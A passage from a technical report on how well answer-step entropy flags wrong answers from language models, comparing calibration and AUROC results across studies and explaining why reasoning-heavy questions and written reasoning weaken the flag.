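The second study better supports the claim that reasoning weakens the flag. All four of its models had a lower AUROC on questions with many steps than on those with few. The drop was 0.08 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.13 for Phi-4, 0.15 for Mistral 24B and 0.19 for Phi-4-mini.

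The questions vary in education level as well as in the number of steps. When Goncharov and colleagues grouped them by education level, Phi-4's AUROC fell from 0.81 for questions at high-school level or below to 0.67 for postgraduate ones, a drop about as large as the one for reasoning. Postgraduate questions may need longer derivations, but they may also depend on rarer facts or have wrong options that are harder to rule out.

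### Accuracy and the flag in earlier chat models

Phi-4 answered 80% of the biology questions correctly but only 37% of the mathematics questions. This matters because the flag generally works better for more accurate models. Plaut and colleagues found this in 2024 with 14 chat models and five multiple-choice tests, using maximum probability instead of entropy. Falcon 7B ranked lowest, with 29% of its answers right and an average AUROC of 0.52. GPT-4 Turbo ranked highest, with 87% right and an AUROC of 0.86. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

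Calibration did not improve in the same way. Most of the models were overconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 14. Plaut and colleagues expected that errors would become easier to flag as models improved but that calibration would stay as poor, at least under the training methods of the time.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well their probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76, respectively. Some difference in how the companies built or trained the models must have affected the probabilities without affecting accuracy.

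Plaut and colleagues also used the flag to withhold answers, with thresholds chosen from only 20 labelled questions. With a 2-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, but 61% of its answers were withheld. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60.0 to 65.2, with just under 10% of its answers withheld. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 73.3 to 73.6, since it made few errors and the penalty for each was smaller.

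The largest gains are the least informative about how well the flag works. Falcon 7B improved from −112.9 to −2.7 points by withholding 95% of its answers, but a model that withholds every answer scores 0. A threshold based on 20 questions can also lower a model's score. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Mistral 7B's score with the 1-point penalty fell from 41.9 to 35.2 because the threshold withheld 40% of its answers, more than half of which were right.

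### How much lucky guesses could explain

A lucky guess is a right answer with high entropy, so it makes the flag look worse. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right answers when the model's accuracy is low.

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the m options at random. If it knows a share K of the answers, its accuracy is

a = K + (1 − K)/m

and therefore

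K = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Suppose also that every known answer has lower entropy than every guess, and that right and wrong guesses have the same spread of entropies. All wrong answers are then guesses. Of the right answers, a share K/a are known, and a wrong answer always has higher entropy than these. The remaining right answers are lucky guesses, and a wrong answer has higher entropy than one of these half the time. This gives

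AUROC = K/a + ½ (1 − K/a)

In the second study, Phi-4-mini correctly answered 67% of the biology questions and 27% of the mathematics questions. The table applies the formula to 1,000 ten-option questions in each subject.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 670 | 270 |
| Known answers | 633 | 189 |
| Lucky guesses | 37 | 81 |
| Wrong answers | 330 | 730 |
| Lucky guesses as a share of right answers | 5% | 30% |
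| Idealised AUROC | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Even if entropy perfectly separated knowing from guessing, the AUROC would be 0.12 lower in mathematics than in biology. The observed gap is 0.20, so guessing could explain a good part of it, perhaps more than half. For Phi-4, perfect separation would give AUROCs of 0.99 in biology and 0.91 in mathematics, a gap of 0.08 compared with the observed 0.17.

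Guessing explains less of the difference between the reasoning labels. Phi-4-mini was right on 48% of the questions labelled as needing few reasoning steps and 33% of those labelled as needing many. For these accuracies, the formula gives idealised AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.89. The observed AUROCs are 0.78 and 0.59, so the observed drop is more than three times as large. For Phi-4, the idealised drop is also about 0.05, and the observed drop is 0.13.

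Guessing doesn't explain the low AUROC in law either. Phi-4 was more accurate in law than in mathematics (47% against 37%), so the idealised AUROC is higher for law, at 0.94, but the observed AUROC is lower (0.69 against 0.73). Guessing also doesn't explain why the AUROC was 0.81 for questions at high-school level or below but 0.74 for graduate-level questions, since Phi-4 got half the questions right in both groups.

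These figures are idealised, and the real values can be higher or lower. A model often rules out some options before it guesses. If it has narrowed ten options down to two, it will be right about half the time with an entropy near 0.69 nats, compared with a tenth of the time and an entropy near 2.30 if it has ruled out nothing. Right guesses would then tend to have lower entropy than wrong ones, and the AUROC could be higher than the formula gives. Misconceptions lower the AUROC, because a model that has learned something false can be wrong with very low entropy. About a sixth of MMLU-Pro questions also have fewer than ten options, which makes lucky guesses somewhat more common than in the table.

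The number of options matters a great deal in Plaut and colleagues' results. Their weakest test by far was WinoGrande, in which a model has to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other four tests. Plaut and colleagues suspected that the score was low because WinoGrande's designers wrote the questions to trick models. But each question has only two options, so half of all guesses are right.

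Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, illustrates the effect. It answered 56% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, so the idealised AUROC is only 0.60, close to the observed 0.57. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a text, it got 66% right, with an idealised AUROC of 0.91 and an observed one of 0.73. Relative to the limit set by guessing, the flag did better on WinoGrande than on HellaSwag.

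Guessing probably also contributes to the correlation between accuracy and AUROC. With four options, the idealised AUROC rises from 0.61 for a model that is right 30% of the time to 0.98 for one that is right 87% of the time. Some of the higher AUROC that Plaut and colleagues found in more accurate models would therefore have occurred even if those models' guesses were no easier to distinguish from their other answers.

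### A larger study with the opposite result

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro and concluded that uncertainty estimates are *more* reliable on reasoning subjects than on knowledge subjects. The average AUROC was over 10% higher on reasoning subjects, and they report the same pattern for all three of their measures. With so many models, the result is hard to attribute to a quirk of one of them. But the study differs from the two above in what it measured, its prompt and how it grouped the subjects.

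All three measures differ from answer-time entropy. The first is the confidence the model states after its answer, as a number from 0 to 100. The second, which Tao and colleagues used for their main comparison of subjects, is Llama 4 Maverick's rating of how much doubt each response expressed through words such as "probably". The third is a geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, so the answer letter has very little influence on it.

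Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a probability of 0.90 each and the other is the answer letter. The geometric mean is 0.90 if the letter has a probability of 0.99, and 0.89 if it has a probability of only 0.40. The mean would therefore barely drop if the model spread its probability across several options at the answer step.

The prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis before the answer letter, so these were not direct answers. Even brief written reasoning may change which subjects look reliable. When Goncharov and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, mathematics became one of Qwen2.5-3B's better subjects. Tao and colleagues also dropped 17% of the responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence value from them.

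The biggest factor in the apparent contradiction is how the subjects are grouped. Tao and colleagues counted mathematics, physics, biology and health as reasoning subjects, and law, philosophy, history and psychology as knowledge subjects, and left out the other six. Biology had the highest AUROC of any subject for almost every model in the first two studies, so it considerably raises the AUROC of whichever group includes it.

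We can check this by applying both groupings to the direct-answer results. The table gives the plain average of the subject AUROCs in each group. In the last two columns, biology and health move to the knowledge side.

| Model | Reasoning, with biology and health | Knowledge, without them | Mathematics and physics only | Knowledge, with biology and health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, first study | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
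| Qwen 72B, first study | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, second study | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4, second study | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With Tao and colleagues' grouping, the reasoning subjects score higher than the knowledge subjects in all four rows. Moving just two subjects reverses the order in every row. The two earlier studies each cover four models, which gives eight sets of results. Reasoning scores higher in six of them with the original grouping, while knowledge scores higher in all eight with the changed grouping, although the difference is sometimes as small as 0.01.

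So the same entropy values can support either conclusion. Neither grouping is obviously right, since a biology question may ask for the name of an organelle or for the outcome of a genetic cross. Labeling individual questions avoids some of this difficulty, so the steady decline from low to high in the second study is better evidence than any ranking of subjects, even though a model supplied the labels. Tao and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to assume that every measure of uncertainty gets worse when a question needs reasoning.

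### Newer models

The subject-by-subject AUROCs for direct answers come from open-weight models released in 2024 or early 2025, all far weaker than today's leading systems. If the trend Plaut and colleagues found has continued, the flag should now work better, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Tao and colleagues reported results for several more accurate models, but only with the whole-response measure. GPT-4.1 answered 79% of MMLU-Pro correctly, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.68. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller version, answered 64% correctly and had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.70. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the AUROC was 0.57 for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.69 for the one with 32 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC no higher than the smallest model's, although it answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

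*Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses the flag on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions to decide which ones the model should attempt a second time. Its thresholds on entropy and maximum probability selected 7,347 questions, or 61%. That may be acceptable if a second attempt takes little compute, but it would be far too many for human reviewers. The share of questions selected also does not show how well entropy ranked right and wrong answers.

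Results from direct answers also may not apply to the same model when it reasons. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher log probability were more likely to be right when the mode was off and more likely to be wrong when it was on.

The closest recent counterpart to the flag is the set of probabilities returned by System One models, or decision models, a new class of product. These models take a description of a case and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. This means there is no answer step to find, but the probabilities don't necessarily come from a next-token distribution. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues tested four of these models in *Decision and System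 One models in rheumatology*, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which can return option probabilities in the same way.

One test used 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish entrance examination for specialist medical training. Jev, the model that popularised the approach, answered 93% of them correctly in Spanish and 92% in English. The probability it gave its chosen option predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.90 in Spanish and 0.92 in English. These AUROCs are as good as Phi-4's in its best subject, but they are based on only 12 wrong answers in Spanish and 14 in English. Clef, another decision model, was almost exactly as accurate as Jev but had lower AUROCs of 0.85 in Spanish and 0.79 in English.

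Madrid-García and colleagues then gave the models descriptions of real patients, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. They scored the 52 cases in which the right diagnosis was on the list. Jev got half of them right, although the average probability it gave its answers was 0.66. Among answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90, 98.5% were correct on the examination questions in Spanish, compared with 11 of 13 on the patient cases. GPT-6 Luna did better on the patient cases, where 21 of its 22 answers at or above that threshold were correct.

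Diagnosing from a full case description requires the model to weigh many findings together, so the decline fits the idea that confidence is less trustworthy when a question needs more than recall. But the cases also involved rare diseases and longer lists of options, and 13 answers are too few to measure an error rate precisely. Still, a threshold chosen on examination questions, where it let through about one error in 65 answers, may not give the same protection on clinical cases.

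## Why missing knowledge raises the entropy and skipped reasoning often does not

The flag probably works better for recall because a missing fact and a skipped step affect the option probabilities differently. If a model hasn't learned a fact, nothing strongly favours one option, so the probability spreads out. If it knows the facts but doesn't finish the derivation, an intermediate result or a familiar-looking option can still get nearly all the probability. There is good evidence for the explanation of missing facts. The evidence on skipped steps is less direct, because experiments show that models often fail to combine facts internally, but few of these experiments measured the entropy of the resulting answers.

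### A known fact and an unknown one

The first of two example knowledge questions is who was the first person to walk on the Moon, with the options Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, Michael Collins and Yuri Gagarin. Much training text links Armstrong to this event, so a model might give him a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is then 0.17 nats.

The second asks who won the 1911 Tour de France, with the options Octave Lapize, Gustave Garrigou, Odile Defraye and Philippe Thys. All four won the race between 1910 and 1913, and Garrigou won in 1911. A model that has seen little text about early cycling may associate all four names with the race but none with 1911. It might assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, which gives an entropy of 1.37 nats, just below the four-option maximum of 1.39. (Both sets of probabilities are invented.) The entropy is high because the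 model lacks the fact that would separate the options, so it gives them similar probabilities.

### First tokens of short factual answers

The same effect appears when there are no options to choose from. In a workshop paper published in September 2026, Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the entropy at the first token of a short factual answer predicts errors. They skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", kept the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and converted the entropy H into a confidence score:

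φ = 1 − H / ln 100

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, H is 0.69 nats and φ is still 0.85, so φ is not the chance that the answer is right.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. Another Qwen model graded the answers. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped all the answers by meaning, and measured how many samples agreed with the original answer. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table gives averages over the three models.

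| | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 24% | 59% | 42% |
| AUROC, first token | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| AUROC, agreement among samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score needs one generated answer instead of eleven, so it uses about 1/11 of the compute for generation, and it doesn't need the extra model that groups answers by meaning. Its advantage in AUROC is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and Gabriel and Wang describe the result as matching the sampling method. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty.

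The AUROC was higher on PopQA, where the models were right much less often. In Plaut and colleagues' multiple-choice results, higher AUROC went with higher accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a guess is rarely right when a model has to produce a name itself, so lucky guesses hardly lower the AUROC, even for a model that knows few of the answers.

### Stopping a step early

When a question has several steps, a model can have much more relevant information and still answer incorrectly. Suppose a jacket costs $80, the shop takes 25% off, and the customer then pays 10% sales tax on the reduced price. What is the total?

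The discount brings the price down to 80 × 0.75 = $60, and the tax raises it to 60 × 1.10 = $66. A test writer might offer these options:

| Option | How a solver could arrive at it |
|---|---|
| A, $60 | Apply the discount and stop |
| B, $66 | Apply the discount, then the tax |
| C, $68 | Subtract 10% from 25% and take 15% off |
| D, $88 | Add the tax and ignore the discount |

A model that answers directly has to do both calculations internally. If it completes only the first, its result exactly matches option A. It might then assign probabilities of 0.90 to A, 0.06 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.01 to D. The entropy is 0.41 nats, so a threshold of 1 nat would not flag the answer. If the model could not do even the first calculation, it might have spread its probability almost evenly and been flagged, so partial progress can make an error harder to detect.

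Skipped reasoning can sometimes raise the entropy. If the internal computation gives $60 and $66 equal support, the entropy is at least 0.69 nats, and a threshold below that would flag the answer. This may be one reason the flag usually still does somewhat better than chance on reasoning-heavy questions.

### How many steps fit inside a direct answer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Every internal step uses some of these layers, and in a direct answer the model can't write down an intermediate result and start again from the first layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a model can complete without writing. In one line of work it covers, many failures happened because the first step finished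 too late in the stack, and rerunning part of the computation could correct some of them.

Experiments usually test this with two-hop questions, where a model must find one fact and use it to look up another. *Physics of Language Models* describes a particularly simple version in its 2026 instalment. The prompt gives the birth years of three people. It then names three more people, matches each to someone in the first group born in the same year, and asks when one of the second group was born. The prompt contains all the information, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from training. None of the models reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Different wordings and answer formats did not change this.

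Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested questions that combine two to four remembered facts. They also asked about each fact separately, so errors caused by missing knowledge can be excluded. The table, calculated from their counts, includes only the combined questions for which the model got every separate fact right.

| Facts to combine | GPT-J 6B: combined question right | Llama 3 8B: combined question right |
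|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| 3 | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| 4 | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

Llama 3 thus failed two fifths of the two-fact questions even though it could supply both facts when asked separately. It failed about three fifths when the question needed three or four facts. Some of the right answers may have come from shortcuts, so the models may have combined the facts less often than the table suggests.

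A more controlled experiment helps explain how a model can learn a fact but be unable to use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on artificial facts of the form "A leads to B". The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

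Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to how the layers divide the work. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers mostly turn the result into an output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate result, but the upper layers must then do the second lookup, which they never learned to do for that fact. The researchers tested this explanation by running the data through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had learned the lookups could also do the second one. This substantially improved performance on the failed questions.

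Larger models can show a similar pattern. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes giving Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o further training on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their ordinary training. Perhaps the models had already used the ordinary facts in many contexts, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but this has not been established.

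GPT-4o, the most capable model in these experiments, is well behind the leading systems of 2026, and newer models may complete more steps internally. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were confident when they failed.

### What can take the place of a missing step

When a model doesn't derive the answer, it still assigns a probability to every option, and associations learned in training can influence those probabilities. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" may give that answer without finding her birth year. It would be right, because she was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. The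 same shortcut would fail for Macaulay Culkin, another American actor, because he was born in 1980, when Moscow hosted. A strong association could produce low entropy in both cases.

Liu and colleagues found signs of such direct recall inside their models. They took the internal state at one layer and inserted it into another prompt to see which names it produced. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, in the state of the question's last token. The first intermediate name appeared later, at layer 5.6, in the state of the last token of the subject's name. If the model always worked through the facts in order, the intermediate name should have appeared first.

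Liu and colleagues call the early appearance of the answer an intuition-like signal, but acknowledge that this interpretation is still a hypothesis. Disrupting the early layers at the end of the question lowered GPT-J's probability for the correct answer, and lowered it more on questions with more facts. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3. On failed questions, the final answer often had no more support than the intermediate names. If a test included one of those names as an option, the model could wrongly choose it with low entropy, or split its probability between that name and the correct answer, which would raise the entropy.

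In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter of the correct option from a model's internal state just before it answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy was 69 percentage points above a baseline of always guessing the most common letter on SciQ, a set of science questions that mainly require recall, but only 11 points above it on MathQA. For Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the probe's accuracy was close to the baseline on both MathQA and LogiQA, a test of logic.

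The contrast was smaller for Qwen, where the improvement was 22 points on BioMixQA, a biomedical knowledge test, and 18 on LogiQA. A probe can't find a correct answer that the model hasn't worked out, so lower accuracy on the reasoning tests may explain part of the difference. The low scores are consistent with unfinished computation, but they don't show what the model had computed instead.

The same study tested how much models depend on recognising an option. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply on SciQ for all six models and on MathQA for most of them. Adding the phrase as an extra wrong option had little effect. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models match options instead of deriving an answer independently. But models may simply tend to avoid "none of the above", which would also produce both results.

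### How the chosen option gets its probability

Two further studies examined how a model turns its preference for an option into a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes to predict which option Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B would choose on easy school science questions and a task that only required copying a colour from the prompt. Immediately after the last option, the probes could predict the chosen option's position in the list. This still worked when the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place, but the probes could not identify the new letter until close to the answer step.

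These models seem to select an option while reading the choices and attach its letter later, which leaves little room for a long derivation. But both tasks were easy, and a model might take longer to settle on an option in a harder question.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how models choose an answer letter. They ran the same question twice with the correct option in different places and copied the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second. In one to three of the middle layers, this changed the letter the model chose, and later layers then increased that letter's probability. The pattern was similar for general exam questions, sentence completion and copying colours, although the models' accuracy on these tasks differed.

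This suggests how a half-finished derivation could end in a confident answer. If the intermediate value of $60 ranks highest in the middle layers, the later layers may increase the probability of A just as they would for a correct result. Wiegreffe and colleagues mainly studied correct answers, so the same increase for wrong ones is a conjecture. Testing it would require questions whose options include a known intermediate value, and a record of the entropy and internal state for each wrong answer.

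### The same failure with high and low entropy

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, measured entropy on a task that models solve poorly. They gave seven models sentences from biomedical abstracts and asked whether each described a direct causal relationship, a conditional one, a correlation or no relationship. Each sentence contains the evidence, so the task mainly requires interpretation. With four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the maximum entropy is 1.39 nats.

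| Model | Answers right | Mean entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.8% | 0.29 |

The Dolly models are Pythia models further trained to follow instructions. At 12 billion parameters, Dolly's entropy was less than half of Pythia's, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. The Pythia models were wrong about as often as Dolly, but their entropy would have exceeded almost any threshold for flagging errors. Qwen gave most of its answers a probability above 0.95, although two thirds of them were wrong.

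So models that fail at a task do not all have similar entropy, and how a model was trained can affect its entropy more than whether it can do the task. These are old models tested on a single, rather unusual task, but the Pythia and Dolly pairs are good evidence that low entropy can appear without any gain in ability.

### False facts and misapplied rules

Errors can come from false knowledge as well as from missing knowledge or skipped reasoning. A model can learn a misconception that is common in its training text the same way it learns a fact. A question about it then needs only recall, but the model favours a wrong option and the entropy is low. Gabriel and Wang warn against expecting their first-token score to catch such confident falsehoods.

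A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though they could answer correctly. The same errors recurred in different settings, so they were not just random slips, and existing methods for reducing errors had limited effect on them. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases from confident errors that may be due to incorrect or incomplete knowledge. The researchers checked that a model consistently answered a direct prompt correctly, then tested whether prompts with the same meaning could make it answer wrongly. Low entropy on a knowledge question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has retrieved the right fact, even if it has stored that fact.

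Legal questions are difficult to classify as knowledge or reasoning questions, because they often require both remembering rules and applying them to particular events. Suppose a buyer posts a letter on Monday accepting a seller's offer. The seller's letter withdrawing the offer arrives on Tuesday, and the buyer's acceptance arrives on Wednesday. Under the traditional common-law rules, an acceptance by post takes effect when it is posted, but a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives, so the two have a contract from Monday.

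A model that doesn't know the rules may spread its probability across the options. A model that knows both rules could still notice that the withdrawal arrived before the acceptance and confidently answer that there is no contract. Confident errors like this may contribute to the flag's poor results in law. Questions such as the one about the most compelling criticism of Llewellyn may also contribute, because more than one option may be defensible and even a right answer can have high entropy. The AUROC for law does not show how much each contributes.

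### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the question itself, for example from ambiguous wording. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

Entropy at the answer step can reflect either data uncertainty or model uncertainty. Sychev and colleagues present it as a measure of data uncertainty but conclude that it mainly reveals a lack of required knowledge, which falls under their definition of model uncertainty. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues attribute the high entropy in their experiment to limits of the models. A model can assign a probability of 0.50 to each of two options because both are defensible or because it has never learned which is right, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

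The standard way to separate the two sources is to compare several models. Imagine training many copies of a model on different samples of text and averaging their option probabilities. The entropy of this average has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the copies + disagreement between the copies

The first part estimates data uncertainty and the second estimates model uncertainty. If every copy assigns 0.50 to A and 0.50 to B, the entropy of the average is 0.69 nats, all of it in the first part. If half the copies are certain of A and the other half are certain of B, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is in the second part because it comes from disagreement between the copies.

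An operator normally has only one model. In the second case, any single copy would have an entropy of zero even though half the copies must be wrong, so the operator could not detect the disagreement from that copy's answer-time entropy. Even comparing copies might not help with the jacket question. If all of them stopped after the discount and were certain of $60, they would agree, and both parts of the entropy would be zero.

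## Why written reasoning makes the answer step look certain

Answer-time entropy often becomes a worse warning of errors when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. By the time the model names its option, the text it has written has usually determined which option that will be, so the entropy is low whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### Predicting a letter after the working is done

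Suppose a shop has 20 lamps. It sells a quarter of them, then finds that one in five of the remaining lamps is broken. How many working lamps are left? The options are 11 (A), 12 (B), 15 (C) and 16 (D). The sale leaves 15 lamps and three of those are broken, so the answer is 12.

The distribution at the answer step depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. If the model's written reasoning ends with "so the result is 12", B will get nearly all the probability. If the model leaves out the broken lamps and writes "so the result is 15", C will get nearly all of it instead. The entropy is low in both cases because the only task left at the answer step is to match a number to a letter, which is easy.

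The uncertainty about the calculation arose before the answer step, for instance after "15 lamps remain", where the model might have continued with the broken lamps or gone straight to a conclusion. Once the model has picked a continuation, every later distribution is conditioned on that choice.

### Entropy within a run and across runs

Suppose someone runs the lamp question ten times, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities so that the reasoning can differ. Six runs end at B and four at C. Each run gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. (These numbers are invented.)

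| | Probability of B | Probability of C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer step in each of the six runs | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 nats |
| Answer step in each of the four runs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 nats |
| Average over all ten runs | 0.598 | 0.402 | 0.67 nats |

Every run looks almost certain at the answer step, yet the ten runs split almost evenly between two answers. A threshold of 0.1 nats, far stricter than the 1 nat used earlier, would still pass all ten, including the four wrong ones.

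The two entropies answer different questions. Write q for the question, r for one particular piece of written reasoning and A for the answer. The entropy at the answer step is H(A | q, r), the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is fixed. The uncertainty about where the model will end up, given only the question, is H(A | q). It comes from averaging over all the reasoning the model might have written:

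p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

The entropy of this average splits into two parts, as it did for many copies of a model, with runs in place of copies:

H(A | q) = average of H(A | q, r) + I(A; R | q)

where the last term, the mutual information, measures how much the final answer depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. In the example, 0.674 = 0.056 + 0.618, so more than nine tenths of the uncertainty is invisible at the answer step. A single run cannot reveal the second term, which is why some checks run the question several times.

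The entropy of a direct answer doesn't supply the missing value either, because it measures the model's uncertainty when it answers without reasoning. On the lamp question, the model might then choose 15, the result of a half-finished calculation, even if most of its written solutions end at B.

The gap between the two entropies matters only when the runs disagree. If all ten runs omit the broken lamps, both entropies are low even though the answer is wrong.

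### Confidence with and without reasoning on MMLU

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct and reasoned answers from seven models on all 57 subjects of MMLU. One prompt asked for only the letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. Both included the same worked example about a car's average speed. They measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose.

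Average confidence rose with reasoning in all seven models. Some increase would be appropriate because accuracy rose too, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Comparing how much reasoning raises the model's probability for right and wrong answers needs some care, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the probability of the chosen letter rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for right answers and from 0.60 to 0.90 for wrong ones, the wrong answers gain more probability (0.30 against 0.09), but their odds rise sixfold while the odds for right answers rise elevenfold. The wrong answers with and without reasoning also come from different sets of questions, since reasoning corrects some errors and introduces others.

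Fu and colleagues dealt with the second problem by looking separately at questions where both prompts led to the same answer. On those questions, accuracy is the same with and without reasoning, so any change in calibration must come from the model's confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Model | All questions: direct | All questions: reasoned | Same answer: direct | Same answer: reasoned |
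|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, the error rose for five of the seven models. It fell for the two OpenAI models, presumably because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to outweigh the extra confidence. On questions where the answer stayed the same, the error rose for all seven models, though by only 0.02 for the OpenAI models and Gemma. Writing out the reasoning therefore raised confidence even when it did not change the answer. The size of this effect varied widely and was smallest in the strongest models tested.

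Confidence in wrong answers also rose considerably in history and moral disputes, subjects where reasoning has little to contribute. Reasoning hardly changed accuracy there and often lowered it slightly.

### Two replies in detail

Fu and colleagues print two replies that show details lost in the averages. The first question asks which of four things is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The correct answer is bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. The model's reasoning claimed that all four were symptoms, which left no option to choose, but it still answered bradycardia. The probability of its answer was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. So confidence can rise even when the reasoning contains no conclusion for the answer step to copy.

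The second question asks which of two actions are clearly morally wrong: shouting at a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and spending the grocery money on weed. The model reasoned that only the second action was wrong and chose the matching option, which was incorrect. It gave that option 94% probability, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning.

If a model puts a probability of 0.94 on a wrong answer among four options, the entropy is between 0.23 and 0.29 nats. A threshold of 1 nat would miss this error. A threshold of 0.1 nats would catch it and still pass an answer with 0.99 on one letter. Written reasoning may therefore compress the useful differences in entropy into a narrow range near zero without removing them. An operator who keeps a threshold chosen on direct answers would then flag almost nothing, even if entropy still ranked wrong answers above correct ones well.

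One example can't show whether the ranking is still good, and neither can the calibration errors. That question needs AUROC.

### The flag's AUROC after reasoning

Goncharov and colleagues measured answer-time entropy after written reasoning for two of the models they tested. They expected this entropy to separate right from wrong answers better than the entropy of direct answers, because uncertainty might build up over the reasoning steps. Instead, overall AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.72 to 0.61 for Phi-4-mini. The table gives the AUROC, with accuracy in brackets.

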